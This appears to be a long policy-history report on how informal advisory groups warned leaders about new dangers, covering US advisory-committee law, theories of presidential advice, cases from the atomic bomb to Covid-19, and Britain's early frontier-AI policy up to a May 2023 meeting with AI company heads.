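# Informal advisory groups on frontier AI risk inside national governments: how they form and how far they influence leaders

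## What an informal advisory group is and how its advice reaches a leader

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Many people who build or study these models think they could cause large-scale harm through cyberattacks, biological weapons made with their help, or a loss of human control over them. No government had a ministry for that risk when it first came up. In several capitals, most visibly Washington and London, a few officials and advisers took it on themselves to explain the risk to the president or prime minister and press for a response.

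An informal advisory group is a small set of officials or advisers who meet repeatedly to inform or persuade a leader, and who have no charter, published membership or legal mandate. Such groups existed long before AI. Leaders use them to get frank advice quickly from people they already trust, and advisers like being able to speak in private. This privacy and informality make it very hard to work out afterwards who changed the leader's mind.

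### Where the definition stops

A formal advisory body is created by a law, an order or at least an announcement, which states its remit and membership. One example is the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which brings in scientists and business people from outside the US government. Another is the "super intelligence" task force that the White House announced in October 2026. According to Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, its job was to get feuding camps in the Cabinet to agree. Formal status doesn't show how much influence a body has, since a president can ignore a chartered council for years and act within the hour on a friend's remark.

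People sit on an interagency committee because of the posts they hold, and they speak for their departments. The American model is the National Security Council, created in 1947. Destler, in *National Security Advice to U.S. Presidents*, distinguished three things that go by its name: a forum where senior officials meet the president, a formal process for planning and decisions, and a staff that works for the president on foreign policy. An informal group may draw on the same people, but attendance depends on personal trust, and an official can drop out without creating a vacancy that must be filled.

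A single adviser may have more influence than any group, but the leader hears that person's advice before anyone else has tested it. A lobby works for a client, a company or a cause, usually from outside government. It can be hard to distinguish from an informal advisory group, because officials also have interests and some executives sincerely believe the warnings they deliver.

Three cases, all with counterparts in Washington in 2026, show how the definition works. Senior officials who meet almost every day without a charter to discuss AI risk and try to persuade the president barely fit the definition, because each holds a high post and the same group would be a task force if the president ordered and announced the meetings. A council with outside members does not fit, since it has a public list of members and a written remit. An investor who telephones the president to argue against a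 new rule does not fit either, because he is a single adviser, or a lobbyist if his holdings stand to gain. Even if he also sits on the council, his call is not council business and will not be minuted.

### The American law on outside advice

The distinction between insiders and outsiders matters legally in the United States. Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) in 1972 to control the growth of committees that advise the government. The definition in the U.S. Code (2024) covers any committee, council, panel, task force "or other similar group" that the president or an agency sets up or uses to obtain advice. Such a group must file a charter before it meets, announce its meetings in the Federal Register (the government's official gazette), hold them in public, keep detailed minutes and open its papers to anyone who asks, except those protected by freedom of information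 law. Its members must represent a fair balance of views, and neither the appointing official nor a special interest may improperly influence them.

Under the U.S. Code (2023), none of this applies to a group whose members are all full-time or "permanent part-time" federal officers or employees. This is partly because Congress wrote the Act with outsiders in mind. Judges have also been reluctant, on constitutional grounds, to read the Act in a way that would stop a president from consulting his own staff in confidence, since that would make it hard for him to decide anything quickly.

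The first leading case arose from a task force that President Clinton appointed in January 1993 to recommend health care reforms. His wife, Hillary Clinton, chaired it, and its other members were cabinet secretaries and senior officials. It received options from a separate working group of about 300 permanent federal employees, about 40 temporary ones and an unknown number of outside consultants. The task force met behind closed doors at least 20 times in April and May. A doctors' association and two other organisations sued for access, arguing that the exemption did not apply because Mrs Clinton held no government job.

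In *AAPS v. Clinton* (1993), the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled that Hillary Clinton counted as a full-time officer or employee under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. It relied mainly on another statute, which provides White House staff for a president's spouse who helps with the president's duties. The judges admitted that the question was close. They preferred this reading because it let them avoid the harder question of whether Congress may open a president's closest advisers to public view at all. Judge Buckley accepted the result but thought the reading strained, since nobody had ever appointed her to the civil service.

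The court set out tests for the working group and sent the case back for more facts. The Act covers people who give advice "as a group, and not as a collection of individuals", and the group must have, in large measure, an organised structure, a fixed membership and a specific purpose. A consultant who comes to one meeting is not a member, but one who attends regularly and takes part just as the members do is a member in fact, whatever his title or authority over decisions, and his presence can make the group lose its exemption. Fletcher, in *Cheney v. United States District Court*, points out that judges created this doctrine of "de facto membership" because the Act does not explain what "composed" of federal employees means. By December 1994 the trial judge, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Association of American Physicians v. Clinton* (1994), considered the health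 care dispute "almost" moot.

A case involving the doctrine reached the Supreme Court under the next administration. In January 2001 President George W. Bush set up an energy policy group under Vice President Cheney and named only federal officials to it. The conservative legal group Judicial Watch and the environmental group Sierra Club alleged that energy executives had participated so fully that they were in effect members. The trial court allowed the plaintiffs to demand documents from the vice president to find out whether this was true. In 2004 the Supreme Court called those demands far too broad ("everything under the sky"), told the appeals court to reconsider the case, and invited it to consider whether the doctrine had any basis in the Act.

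In May 2005, all eight judges of the D.C. Circuit held in *In re Cheney* (2005) that a committee in the Executive Office of the President keeps its exemption as long as the president has given only federal officials a vote or, if the committee works by consensus, a veto. An outsider does not become a member by attending meetings, or even by persuading everyone in the room. The court compared such a person to an aide who accompanies a senator to a hearing and may have great influence without being a member of the committee. The case ended because the plaintiffs had not clearly alleged that outsiders had a vote or a veto, and the group's staff had stated that only federal employees attended its meetings. The National Security Archive (2005), a research institute that had supported the call for disclosure, noted the same day that the ruling also ended the attempt to learn who had taken part.

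In 1993 the appeals court said that membership of a committee did not depend on decision-making authority. In 2005 it ruled that, for committees close to the president, membership depends only on that authority. The daily meetings of senior officials are therefore clearly exempt, and would remain so if chief executives joined by telephone every week, provided that none of them could vote on or block a recommendation. The Act covers the council with outside members but not the investor who advises by telephone, because one person is not a committee. The 1993 court left open whether a "special government employee", who may work for the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping an outside career, counts as full-time. An investor who advises the White House on those terms could, in principle, bring a group he belongs to within the Act.

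In practice, this rewards informality. According to the 2005 judgment, a president can either appoint outsiders as members and accept publicity, or appoint only federal employees and keep the discussion confidential. Confidential discussions may still leave some record, because the Presidential Records Act of 1978 requires White House staff to preserve their papers. But the public cannot see those papers until five years after the president leaves office, and the president can keep confidential advice closed for up to twelve years.

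Britain has no equivalent of FACA. Its rules cover people and decisions but hardly touch meetings. Special advisers are political appointees who serve ministers as temporary civil servants. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 exempts them from competitive appointment and the duty of impartiality, but forbids them to authorise public spending, manage civil servants other than fellow special advisers, or use powers that belong to ministers. It also requires the government to report their number and cost to Parliament each year. Cabinet committees are the formal counterpart of informal advisory groups. The prime minister decides which committees exist and who sits on them. Under the Cabinet Manual of 2011, the government's guide to its own procedures, their decisions bind all ministers as if the full Cabinet had made them. The government publishes their membership but keeps their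 discussions secret. If a few advisers meet in Downing Street to discuss AI, neither set of rules covers them as a group, and they need no charter. A request for their papers will probably fall under the policy-making exemption in the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which applies unless the public interest in disclosure is greater.

### Six ways to the leader

The chief of staff is the most important gatekeeper for a group's advice because he or she controls which people and papers reach the leader. The chief of staff runs the diary, decides which papers go into the evening folder and often speaks to the leader last, after visitors leave. In Downing Street, the prime minister's principal private secretary, a career official, shares much of this work. A group that includes the chief of staff hardly needs another channel, but one that must ask him or her for a short meeting competes with the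 week's crises for the leader's time.

The national security staff have a regular reason to see the leader, and they can add a new danger to an existing agenda. But in their history of the American national security advisers, Daalder and Destler write that the adviser must both counsel the president in confidence and represent other departments' views fully and faithfully. An adviser who becomes known for campaigning on AI risk may lose the trust needed for the second task.

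A cabinet member has a department, a budget and often the legal power to act alone. When a finance minister says that AI-assisted hackers could bring down a bank, the leader hears it from the person who would have to deal with the consequences. But cabinet members also have rivals, and a colleague whose department would lose influence will probably object.

Intelligence agencies reach the leader through regular briefings, such as the President's Daily Brief in the United States. Leaders tend to take secret material seriously, so an assessment that a foreign state could misuse an AI model will carry more authority than a think-tank paper. By convention, briefers describe threats but do not recommend policy, so the briefings are a good way to alert a leader to a danger, but someone else has to propose a response.

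Outsiders can also call a leader directly, bypassing all the channels above. They need no memorandum, and people who disagree may not learn of the conversation until the decision is out. Such contact can begin long before a leader takes office. In June 2024, according to The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China*, two executives of the AI company OpenAI showed Donald Trump, then a candidate, a video generator during a campaign stop in Las Vegas. Trump asked what would happen if foreign adversaries used AI to impersonate him, and they told him that techniques such as watermarking could limit the risk. One of his early briefings on an AI danger therefore seems to have come from people selling the product, although the account rests on anonymous sources. In 2026, administration officials complained to AI companies that they could hardly build a consensus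 while chief executives called the president themselves, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that the Hindustan Times republished as *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*.

Published work is the slowest channel and the only one open to anyone. John F. Kennedy read Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, a history of how the First World War began, shortly before the Cuban missile crisis. His brother Robert recalled in *Thirteen Days* that the president talked about Tuchman's lesson about miscalculation during the crisis. Books and essays leave a dated public record, which helps historians. But a leader who quotes an essay may have found it himself or got it from an aide who wanted him to read it, and if it came from an aide, the aide matters more than the author.

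### Two theories of when advice counts

Two political science theories of presidential advice bear directly on small groups. George (1972), in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, argued that a president should make use of disagreement among officials. Under his system of "multiple advocacy", the president, or someone acting for him, makes sure that every serious option has an advocate, evens out the advocates' resources, and catches breakdowns in the process before they distort the choice.

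The second task matters most here, because George's idea of resources goes beyond staff and expertise. The notes to *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* also count access to the president, the president's trust, responsibility for carrying out a policy, and allies in Congress or the press. A debate between an official who meets the president once a month and a friend who can call him at midnight is lopsided, however good the official's arguments are. George also mentions a case in which process made the difference. Only the army really wanted to keep America's biological weapons, but neither the secretary of defense nor the secretary of state would accept the political damage of proposing to give them up. The question had never reached the president until formal policy studies under Nixon's reorganised National Security Council helped bring it to him, and he renounced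 the weapons.

Appointing a devil's advocate, one person who argues the unpopular side, is a less demanding substitute. *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*, a later review of three decades of research, found that this helps somewhat against conformity but is hard to do well.

The main objection to George is that multiple advocacy expects presidents to adapt to a method that may not suit the way they think. Mitchell, who compared advisory systems across administrations, raises this objection and also argues that a president rarely changes his system after setting it in motion. If Mitchell is right, advisers who want a balanced debate on AI will probably not get one from a leader who prefers to decide by telephone, and they might do better to find a person whose calls he takes.

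John Kingdon's theory explains when proposals become policy. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on interviews with people who worked on federal health and transport policy, he described three largely separate streams in government. In the first, officials come to see a condition as a problem, perhaps because an indicator changes or a disaster happens. In the second, specialists develop and discard proposals, often for years without attention from anyone powerful. The third is politics, which includes elections, changes of personnel and the national mood. Occasionally a "policy window" opens, usually because of a pressing problem or a political change. A stalled proposal can then become policy if someone joins the three streams before the window closes. Kingdon called people who do this policy entrepreneurs, and the successful ones have a claim to a hearing,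 political connections and, above all, persistence. Windows close when attention moves on, when the people in office change, or when nobody has a workable proposal ready.

Kingdon's theory implies that a small group with no formal power should draft its proposal before an alarming event occurs. Critics, including Gary Mucciaroni in a 1992 article, doubted that problems, proposals and politics develop as independently as the theory requires. Frontier AI gives some support to that doubt, because the same few companies build the models that frighten officials, propose remedies and give money to politicians. When an event creates an opportunity to change policy, a favoured solution may therefore already be attached to it.

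### Judging whether a group mattered

"Influence" covers too much to be useful as one word. Four levels of it are worth keeping apart:

1. Access to the leader. Members of the group, or their papers, get through.
2. A change in the leader's stated view. He or she says something about the risk that differs from what came before.
3. A change in a decision. The leader signs, delays, rewrites or drops something.
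4. A change that is carried out. Agencies hire the people, spend the money and run the tests.

A group can skip a level. For example, a president may sign an executive order (a written instruction to federal agencies, which a later president can revoke) to placate his staff while saying in public that the danger is exaggerated. The group has then reached level three without level two. Many apparent successes fail at the fourth level, because an order with no budget or deadline can lapse without anyone repealing it. Preventing a decision also counts, so an adviser who gets a draft order withdrawn has reached the third level, even though no document will record it.

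It is much easier to show that an advisory group had access to a leader than that it changed the leader's decision. Diaries, visitor logs, photographs and ministers' published lists of meetings all record access, and people who have seen the leader tend to mention it. Showing causation depends on knowing what the leader would have done otherwise. Before making a decision on AI, the leader may have heard the same warning from a cabinet member, an intelligence briefer, chief executives and television, and may have had an electoral reason to act anyway.

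Much of what the public knows about AI advice in Washington comes from anonymous sources, who usually took part in the quarrel they describe. Aides who lost an argument have a reason to blame a rival's secret phone call, because that is less embarrassing than admitting the president never agreed with them. The rival's friends may tell the same story because it makes him look powerful. One such claim from 2026 was that a last-minute call persuaded the president to drop an order. According to an article in the Hindustan Times, a senior aide told colleagues this, and people who knew of it told reporters. The claim may well be right, but it is second-hand evidence about a conversation between two people, and the article quotes neither of them on it.

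Some kinds of evidence that a group influenced a decision are more reliable than others. A memorandum written before the decision is better than a recollection from after it. If the final text of an order repeats unusual wording from a group's draft, coincidence is unlikely. Testimony is strongest when it runs against the speaker's interest, as when an opponent of a measure credits the people who pushed it through. Without such evidence, it may be known only that the group met with the leader and that the leader then acted. That establishes access and makes influence plausible, but the leader may already have decided and let the meeting go ahead out of courtesy.

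## Earlier small groups that warned leaders of new dangers, 1939 to 2020

Historians can judge advice better once the archives are open and the advisers have written their memoirs, and four older warnings have more or less reached that stage. Physicists warned Franklin Roosevelt about an atomic bomb in 1939, Niels Bohr warned Roosevelt and Churchill about an arms race in 1944, biologists briefed Bill Clinton on germ weapons in 1998, and a chain of government doctors raised the alarm over the coronavirus in early 2020. Bohr was one man with influential friends rather than a group, but his case is the clearest example of an adviser who gained access to leaders without getting results.

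### Einstein's letter and the atomic bomb, 1939 to 1942

German chemists discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms can split. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, feared that Germany would use a chain reaction of splitting atoms to build a bomb. He consulted two fellow émigrés, Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner, and drafted a letter to the president. Albert Einstein, whose name would get it read, signed it on 2 August 1939.

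They sent the letter to Roosevelt through Alexander Sachs, a Wall Street economist. The Department of Energy, in its history of the bomb project, calls Sachs a longtime friend and unofficial adviser of the president. He saw Roosevelt on 11 October, ten weeks after Einstein had signed the letter. The outbreak of war in Europe had delayed him, according to DocsTeach's *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt*, a teaching page on the document.

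Roosevelt acted quickly, and on 19 October 1939 he wrote to Einstein that he had set up a committee of civilians and officers to study uranium. It met two days later under Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards, and Sachs, Szilard, Wigner and Teller attended. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account that the US government released in 1945, says the committee met "very informally". In its report of 1 November, the committee named atomic power and an atomic bomb as possibilities and asked for 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide for measurements.

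Within three weeks, the émigrés had access, a decision and an official committee that backed their experiments, but very little followed. The first money, $6,000 from the army and navy for materials, came only in February 1940. Briggs was a cautious administrator, and many American physicists doubted that anyone could finish a bomb in time for the war, a doubt the émigrés could not settle. Einstein's letter had itself suggested that such a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft and would have to be carried into a port by boat.

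The missing calculation came from Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, England. In early 1940 they worked out that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of the rare isotope uranium-235. Their estimate was far too low, but it made a bomb look practical. The British government set up the MAUD Committee to investigate, and in July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb could be ready in about two years and carried by existing aircraft. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, this report was the turning point for the American effort because it contained specific plans from scientists whom both Roosevelt and his science advisers trusted.

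The British had been sending their papers to Briggs and hearing almost nothing back. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working in Birmingham, flew over in late August to find out why. The Nuclear Museum's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* quotes his recollection of his distress at learning that Briggs "had put the reports in his safe" and shown them to nobody on his committee. Oliphant went to Ernest Lawrence, a physicist at Berkeley, who, according to the museum, helped get the message to Vannevar Bush.

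Unlike Sachs, Bush had staff, contracts and a regular reason to see the president, because he ran the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which Roosevelt had created in June 1941. On 9 October 1941, almost two years after Sachs's visit, Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. Bush (1942), in *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt*, reported that he had since sped up the work on the president's instructions, and that policy questions had stayed with five people: himself, Wallace, War Secretary Henry Stimson, General George Marshall and the chemist James Conant.

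An American review estimated that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235, and that separating enough of it would cost $50 million to $100 million. Bush sent the review to the White House on 27 November. According to Atomic Archive, Roosevelt replied on 19 January 1942, six weeks after Pearl Harbor and 27 months after Sachs's visit, with a handwritten "OK" and advice to keep the paper in Bush's safe.

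The Department of Energy calls Roosevelt's approval of October 1939 "merely the first decision among many", which fits the dates better than the common view, repeated by DocsTeach, that Einstein's letter launched the Manhattan Project. Two men in another country, working independently of the letter, made the calculation that changed minds in Washington. The uranium committee did pay for early experiments with graphite, and Bush inherited the results, so the letter may have saved some months, though nobody can say how many.

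### Niels Bohr's two audiences, 1944

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and became a consultant to the Allied bomb project. He worried most about the aftermath. He reasoned that the basic physics was no secret, so the Soviet Union would sooner or later build a bomb too. He thought that if Stalin first learned of the weapon when his allies used it, Stalin would take their silence as a threat and an arms race would begin. Bohr therefore wanted Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin, while he was still an ally, that the project existed, though not how the bomb worked, and to propose some form of joint control.

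Margaret Gowing told the story from the British files in her official history, *Britain and Atomic Energy, 1939–1945* (1964). Bohr had influential friends. In Washington, Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice close to Roosevelt, took up his case early in 1944 and came away believing that the president wanted to explore it. In London, Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, suggested in March that the government consider telling the Russians. Churchill wrote "I do not agree" on the paper. Bohr's supporters still got him a meeting with the prime minister on 16 May. It lasted about half an hour, and Churchill spent much of it arguing with his own scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell. Bohr, who spoke softly and at length, did not manage to present his argument.

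Roosevelt received Bohr on 26 August for more than an hour and was charming. By Bohr's account, the president agreed that someone should approach Stalin and promised to raise it with Churchill. In September the two leaders met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and initialled a note rejecting any disclosure to the world as a step towards international control. They also called for enquiries to ensure that Bohr was "responsible for no leakage of information, particularly to the Russians".

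Churchill's opposition was enough to block the plan because, under the Quebec Agreement he and Roosevelt had signed in August 1943, neither country could pass information about the bomb to anyone else without the other's consent. Roosevelt also had a habit of letting visitors think he agreed with them, so his warmth was poor evidence of his views. The Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitza had written to invite Bohr to Moscow, which gave Churchill a reason to suspect Bohr, although Bohr had told British security about the letter. Neither Frankfurter nor Anderson was at Hyde Park to speak up for Bohr.

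Bohr was right that secrecy would fail, since Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, was already passing its secrets to Moscow. It is unclear whether Stalin would have accepted joint control, and nobody proposed it to him in time. The United States proposed international control at the United Nations in June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan.

### The biologists at Clinton's Cabinet table, 1998

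The biologists who met Clinton had an easier task, because he was already worried. Richard Clarke, who handled counterterrorism on the National Security Council staff, convened them. *Terrorists and biological weapons* (Wright, 2006), a critical history that draws on interviews with nine people involved in the policy, gives the fullest account. Clarke wanted more money for defence against germ weapons. Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, warned him that departments would divert it to their favourite projects unless he first frightened the department heads.

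In March, Clarke put about forty senior officials, including cabinet members, through a secret exercise. In the scenario, an invented virus that looked like smallpox but killed by haemorrhagic fever spread through California and the Southwest, and Clarke demanded to know what each department would do. Nobody discussed whether terrorists could make such a virus.

On 10 April seven outside experts sat at the Cabinet table with the president, while cabinet members and aides watched from the seats behind. The list in the White House's *Roundtable on Genetic Engineering and Biological Weapons* (1998) includes Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate; Craig Venter, who ran a genetics institute; and Frank Young, a former head of emergency preparedness at the Public Health Service. According to Wright, those three had also helped Clarke choose the experts. Nearly all the experts focused on how unprepared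 the country was. Only Barbara Rosenberg, of the Federation of American Scientists, pressed for strengthening the treaty that bans biological weapons, and her point made little impression. Lucy Shapiro, a Stanford biologist, set aside her short script and explained the genetics of antibiotic resistance to Clinton. This led to her informally advising White House staff under both Clinton and George W. Bush, according to *The Lasker~Koshland Special Achievement Award in Medical Science awarded to Lucy Shapiro*.

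The meeting produced no decision. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry* (1998), held the same day, the press secretary told reporters not to expect any specific plan from it. The experts set out their plan afterwards in a report that Young prepared. He had thought of asking for about $100 million a year, but Lederberg insisted on at least five times as much. All seven endorsed a request for almost $2 billion over five years, including $420 million for a national stockpile of antibiotics and vaccines.

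On 22 May, six weeks after the roundtable, Clinton announced a programme in a speech at the Naval Academy. The White House's *Preparedness for a Biological Weapons Attack* (1998) lists its four parts: disease surveillance, training and equipment for emergency workers, a civilian stockpile, and research on new medicines and vaccines. One directive issued with the speech made Clarke national coordinator for counterterrorism, and another covered critical information networks. A third, on keeping the government running after an attack, followed in October.

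On 8 June, Clinton asked Congress for another $294 million, according to the White House's *President Requests Additional Funding for Protection Against Biological and Chemical Terrorism* (1998). Of this, $94 million was for the stockpile and surveillance, $10 million for research and $190 million for equipment, training and planning. The spending law he signed on 21 October gave the health department $139 million in emergency money to prepare for a chemical or biological attack, and the White House's *Statement by the President* (1998) lists $127 million of that for the stockpile and better surveillance. By Wright's figures, the department's budget for such work rose from $15.9 million to $173.1 million in a year.

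Just over six months passed between the advice at the Cabinet table and the appropriation. The seven experts' influence is much harder to establish, because pressure had been building for three years. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, and Iraq admitted to having had a biological weapons programme. Clarke (1999), in *Finding the right balance against bioterrorism*, named the attack and Iraq's weapons as the events that had drawn the government's attention. Congress voted money in 1996 to train local emergency crews. In November 1997 Defense Secretary William Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and claimed that the same amount of anthrax would kill half of Washington. A month later Venter recommended that Clinton read Richard Preston's *The Cobra Event*, a thriller in which a scientist attacks New York with an engineered virus.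 The book alarmed Clinton, who urged his officials to read it and raised the danger of biological weapons in his State of the Union address in January 1998.

Steven Simon, one of Clarke's aides, told Wright he thought the president had made up his mind before the roundtable. Clinton nearly admitted this in January 1999, when he said how relieved he had been to have "experts to cite on my concern", so that nobody thought he was "just reading too many novels late at night". On this evidence, the seven gave him support and a cost estimate but did not change his mind. They probably increased the sum and made the stockpile a higher priority, though an Institute of Medicine committee that included Lederberg had already recommended hospital stockpiles of antidotes in the January before the roundtable.

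Nobody at the meeting argued the sceptics' case, and George had designed "multiple advocacy" to prevent this kind of one-sided briefing. Paul Pillar, deputy director of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, thought that the focus on chemical and germ attacks took money from defences against more likely ones. Congress's auditors had complained in 1997 that the spending was not based on a sound assessment of the threat. Critics also accused Venter and Thomas Monath, a vaccine company executive, of using the meeting to promote their businesses. In August 1998 al-Qaeda attacked two American embassies in Africa with ordinary bombs and killed 224 people. In 2001 letters containing anthrax killed five Americans, but the FBI eventually concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory.

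### The Red Dawn emails, 2020

In January 2020 Duane Caneva, chief medical officer at the Department of Homeland Security, began hosting an email exchange among doctors and officials who had worked on pandemics for years. They called it Red Dawn, after a 1984 film about an invasion of the United States. One of them, the physician James Lawler, described it in Good Morning America's *As coronavirus threatened invasion* as "a pretty good kitchen cabinet" whose members spoke without filters. They also had a proposal ready, which is an advantage under Kingdon's theory. Carter Mecher, a senior medical adviser at the Department of Veterans Affairs, had helped the George W. Bush administration plan school closures and social distancing for the early stages of a flu pandemic.

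On 28 January, when the United States had five confirmed cases, Mecher wrote to the group about the early figures from China. He judged that the virus spread at least as easily as flu and killed a share of patients comparable to the worst flu season. The estimate was rough and based on incomplete data, but it was good enough to act on. He concluded, "Any way you cut it, this is going to be bad." He added that the group had made fun of him for "screaming to close the schools", and that he now wanted to close colleges and universities too. The text is in *Any Way You Cut It, This Is Going to Be Bad* (2020).

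By mid-March the email list had grown from a handful of people to dozens. *We Are Flying Blind*, by American Oversight, a group that sues for government records, describes several messages that included Surgeon General Jerome Adams. American Oversight also obtained papers showing that Robert Kadlec, the health department's head of emergency preparedness, asked the email group for help. It found that Mecher circulated a "list of actions to take now" at Kadlec's request on 27 February, covering early prescription refills, bringing forward planned operations and separate triage for patients with respiratory symptoms. In a 5 March email that American Oversight released with the writer's name blacked out, someone on the chain urged simple rules for everybody: stay home if anyone in the household is ill, close schools and avoid crowds.

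These readers were important, but they ranked a step or two below the people who saw the president every day. Lipton, Sanger and colleagues (2020), in *He Could Have Seen What Was Coming*, reported that by the third week of February the government's senior health experts wanted to recommend social distancing to Donald Trump. Before they could, Nancy Messonnier, a federal health official, warned publicly on 25 February that daily life might be severely disrupted. Share prices fell, Trump was angry, and the experts' planned meeting with him did not take place.

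On 16 March, 48 days after Mecher's email, Trump announced new federal guidelines asking Americans to work and study at home where possible and to avoid gatherings of more than ten people. The guidelines resembled what the group had wanted, but by then Italy was in lockdown, the World Health Organization had declared a pandemic and many states had closed their schools. Researchers at Imperial College London had also projected about 2.2 million American deaths if nobody did anything. Red Dawn may have helped officials prepare for the decision, but it is hard to find evidence that it made the decision come sooner.

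### How far four chosen cases can be trusted

People remember these cases because of what came after them. Historians care about Einstein's letter because America built the bomb, and reporters went looking for the Red Dawn emails because the pandemic was a disaster. Political scientists call choosing cases by their results "selecting on the outcome", and Barbara Geddes showed in a 1990 article how badly it can mislead. Scholars who studied a few fast-growing economies had linked growth to governments that kept trade unions weak, but the link largely disappeared when she looked at a wider range of developing countries. Similarly, even if every famous group of advisers had a friend close to the leader, this would be little evidence that the friend made a difference unless the forgotten groups lacked one.

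Failed groups rarely leave many records. In July 1945 Szilard tried again, with a petition asking President Truman to give Japan a chance to accept published surrender terms before he used the atomic bomb. Seventy scientists signed it, but it stalled in the chain of command and never reached him. Historians can study that failure because the petition was a written document that the government later declassified. A few officials who only talked, and gave up after a chief of staff refused them a meeting, would leave no record to declassify. Even the Red Dawn emails became public partly by luck, since some of those released came from a county government in Washington State.

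These cases also leave out false alarms. The atomic bomb, the arms race and the pandemic were all real, so every hesitation looks foolish in hindsight. In 1976 experts told President Ford that a new swine flu might cause a pandemic, and he backed a plan to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people were vaccinated before the government stopped the programme that December, and the pandemic never came. A leader who knows this history has some reason to wait for better evidence.

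The three delays are also hard to compare. Nobody knew whether a bomb would work during much of the 27 months before Roosevelt's "OK", and part of that time was spent finding out. Clinton's six-month delay mostly followed the congressional calendar. The 48-day delay in 2020 was the shortest but probably did the most harm, because infections were doubling every few days.

Four cases are still enough to refute a general claim, though they give weaker support to any positive rule. Bohr's experience shows that a leader can listen politely without acting, and the uranium committee's shows that a president can decide within days and still get almost nothing done for two years. In 1941 and 1998 the advice went furthest once an official with a place in the White House organization, Bush or Clarke, took it up himself. But Kadlec had a senior post and a budget, and these were not enough to get the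 health experts' advice adopted in February 2020.

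## Britain, 2020 to 2023: from a few Downing Street advisers to a government institute

In January 2020 Dominic Cummings, chief adviser to Prime Minister Boris Johnson, published a blog post inviting "weirdos and misfits with odd skills" to apply for jobs in Downing Street. James Phillips, a neuroscientist, was one of the outsiders who joined, becoming the prime minister's special adviser on science and technology. Ben Warner, who advised Johnson on data and digital matters, set up a data science unit there the same year. According to Government Transformation's *Permission to go*, he wanted to make Downing Street "a more intelligent customer" for technology, and a pilot fellowship brought in about eight more people.

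Phillips and his colleagues often talked to researchers at AI companies. In his *Spectator* article *Mind games*, Phillips (2023) recalled that these researchers thought they were much closer to superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence, than anyone was saying in public. Some were frightened of their own systems, which did things they could not understand or predict.

Phillips's article names no minister who heard the warning and no decision that it changed. Johnson had raised the subject before the recruits arrived, asking the UN General Assembly in September 2019 whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race". *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, notes that no policy followed immediately. The National AI Strategy of 2021 dealt mostly with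 bias, transparency and jobs, though a section near the end proposed future work on catastrophic risks. Phillips's team may have contributed to that section, but he does not claim that it did. In July 2022 another policy paper told regulators to concentrate on high-risk concerns and not on "hypothetical or low risks", which was nearly the opposite of what the researchers had been saying in private.

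By then Cummings had been gone for more than a year and Johnson was close to leaving office. The early advisers had access to the prime minister because they worked in the same building, but there is little sign that they influenced him. They were also competing with the pandemic and Brexit for his time.

After leaving, Phillips co-wrote *A New National Purpose* (Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues, 2023), a report for the former prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague that proposed a national laboratory to study and test advanced AI. By the time it appeared in June 2023, the government had already announced its own taskforce. In *The Spectator* that October, Phillips compared the taskforce with the one that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines. Everyone had known what the vaccine team was for and why it was urgent, he wrote, whereas governments still did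 not agree that AI was a big risk.

### March to May 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after Rishi Sunak became prime minister. Sunak liked technology and wanted Britain to be a "science superpower", and in February 2023 he created a new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In March the government launched an AI taskforce with industry, modelled on the vaccine one. The government committed £100 million in April, and the taskforce's first aim was largely to give Britain some capability of its own in large AI models. A white paper on regulation, also published in March, only briefly mentioned existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival) and described it as grave but improbable.

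In April 2023 Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had put money into the AI company Anthropic and held no government post at the time, published an essay in the *Financial Times* calling on governments and companies to slow the race to "God-like AI". He thought the public and governments would probably wake up only after someone misused the technology and caused a catastrophe. The essay spread widely, but no public evidence shows whether Sunak read it before he acted.

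Sir Jeremy Fleming, head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, also gave the Cabinet an official briefing that month on AI's capabilities and risks. Downing Street would describe only one of the risks, disinformation, according to the Jersey Evening Post. Sunak closed the discussion by saying that AI could be "one of the most important policies we pursue in the next few years". When a reporter asked about a threat to humanity's existence, his spokesman did not use the word "existential" but said the government was "well aware" of the potential risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work.

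On 24 May Sunak and his officials met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who brought some of their advisers. Perrigo (2025) described the meeting in *Ground zero for AI safety*, an article for *Time*, using accounts from two unnamed people who knew about it. After some polite talk about economic opportunities, Sunak surprised the executives by asking about the risks and why they had signed a declaration that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He invited them to a safety summit in the autumn, and each agreed to let the government test new models before release.

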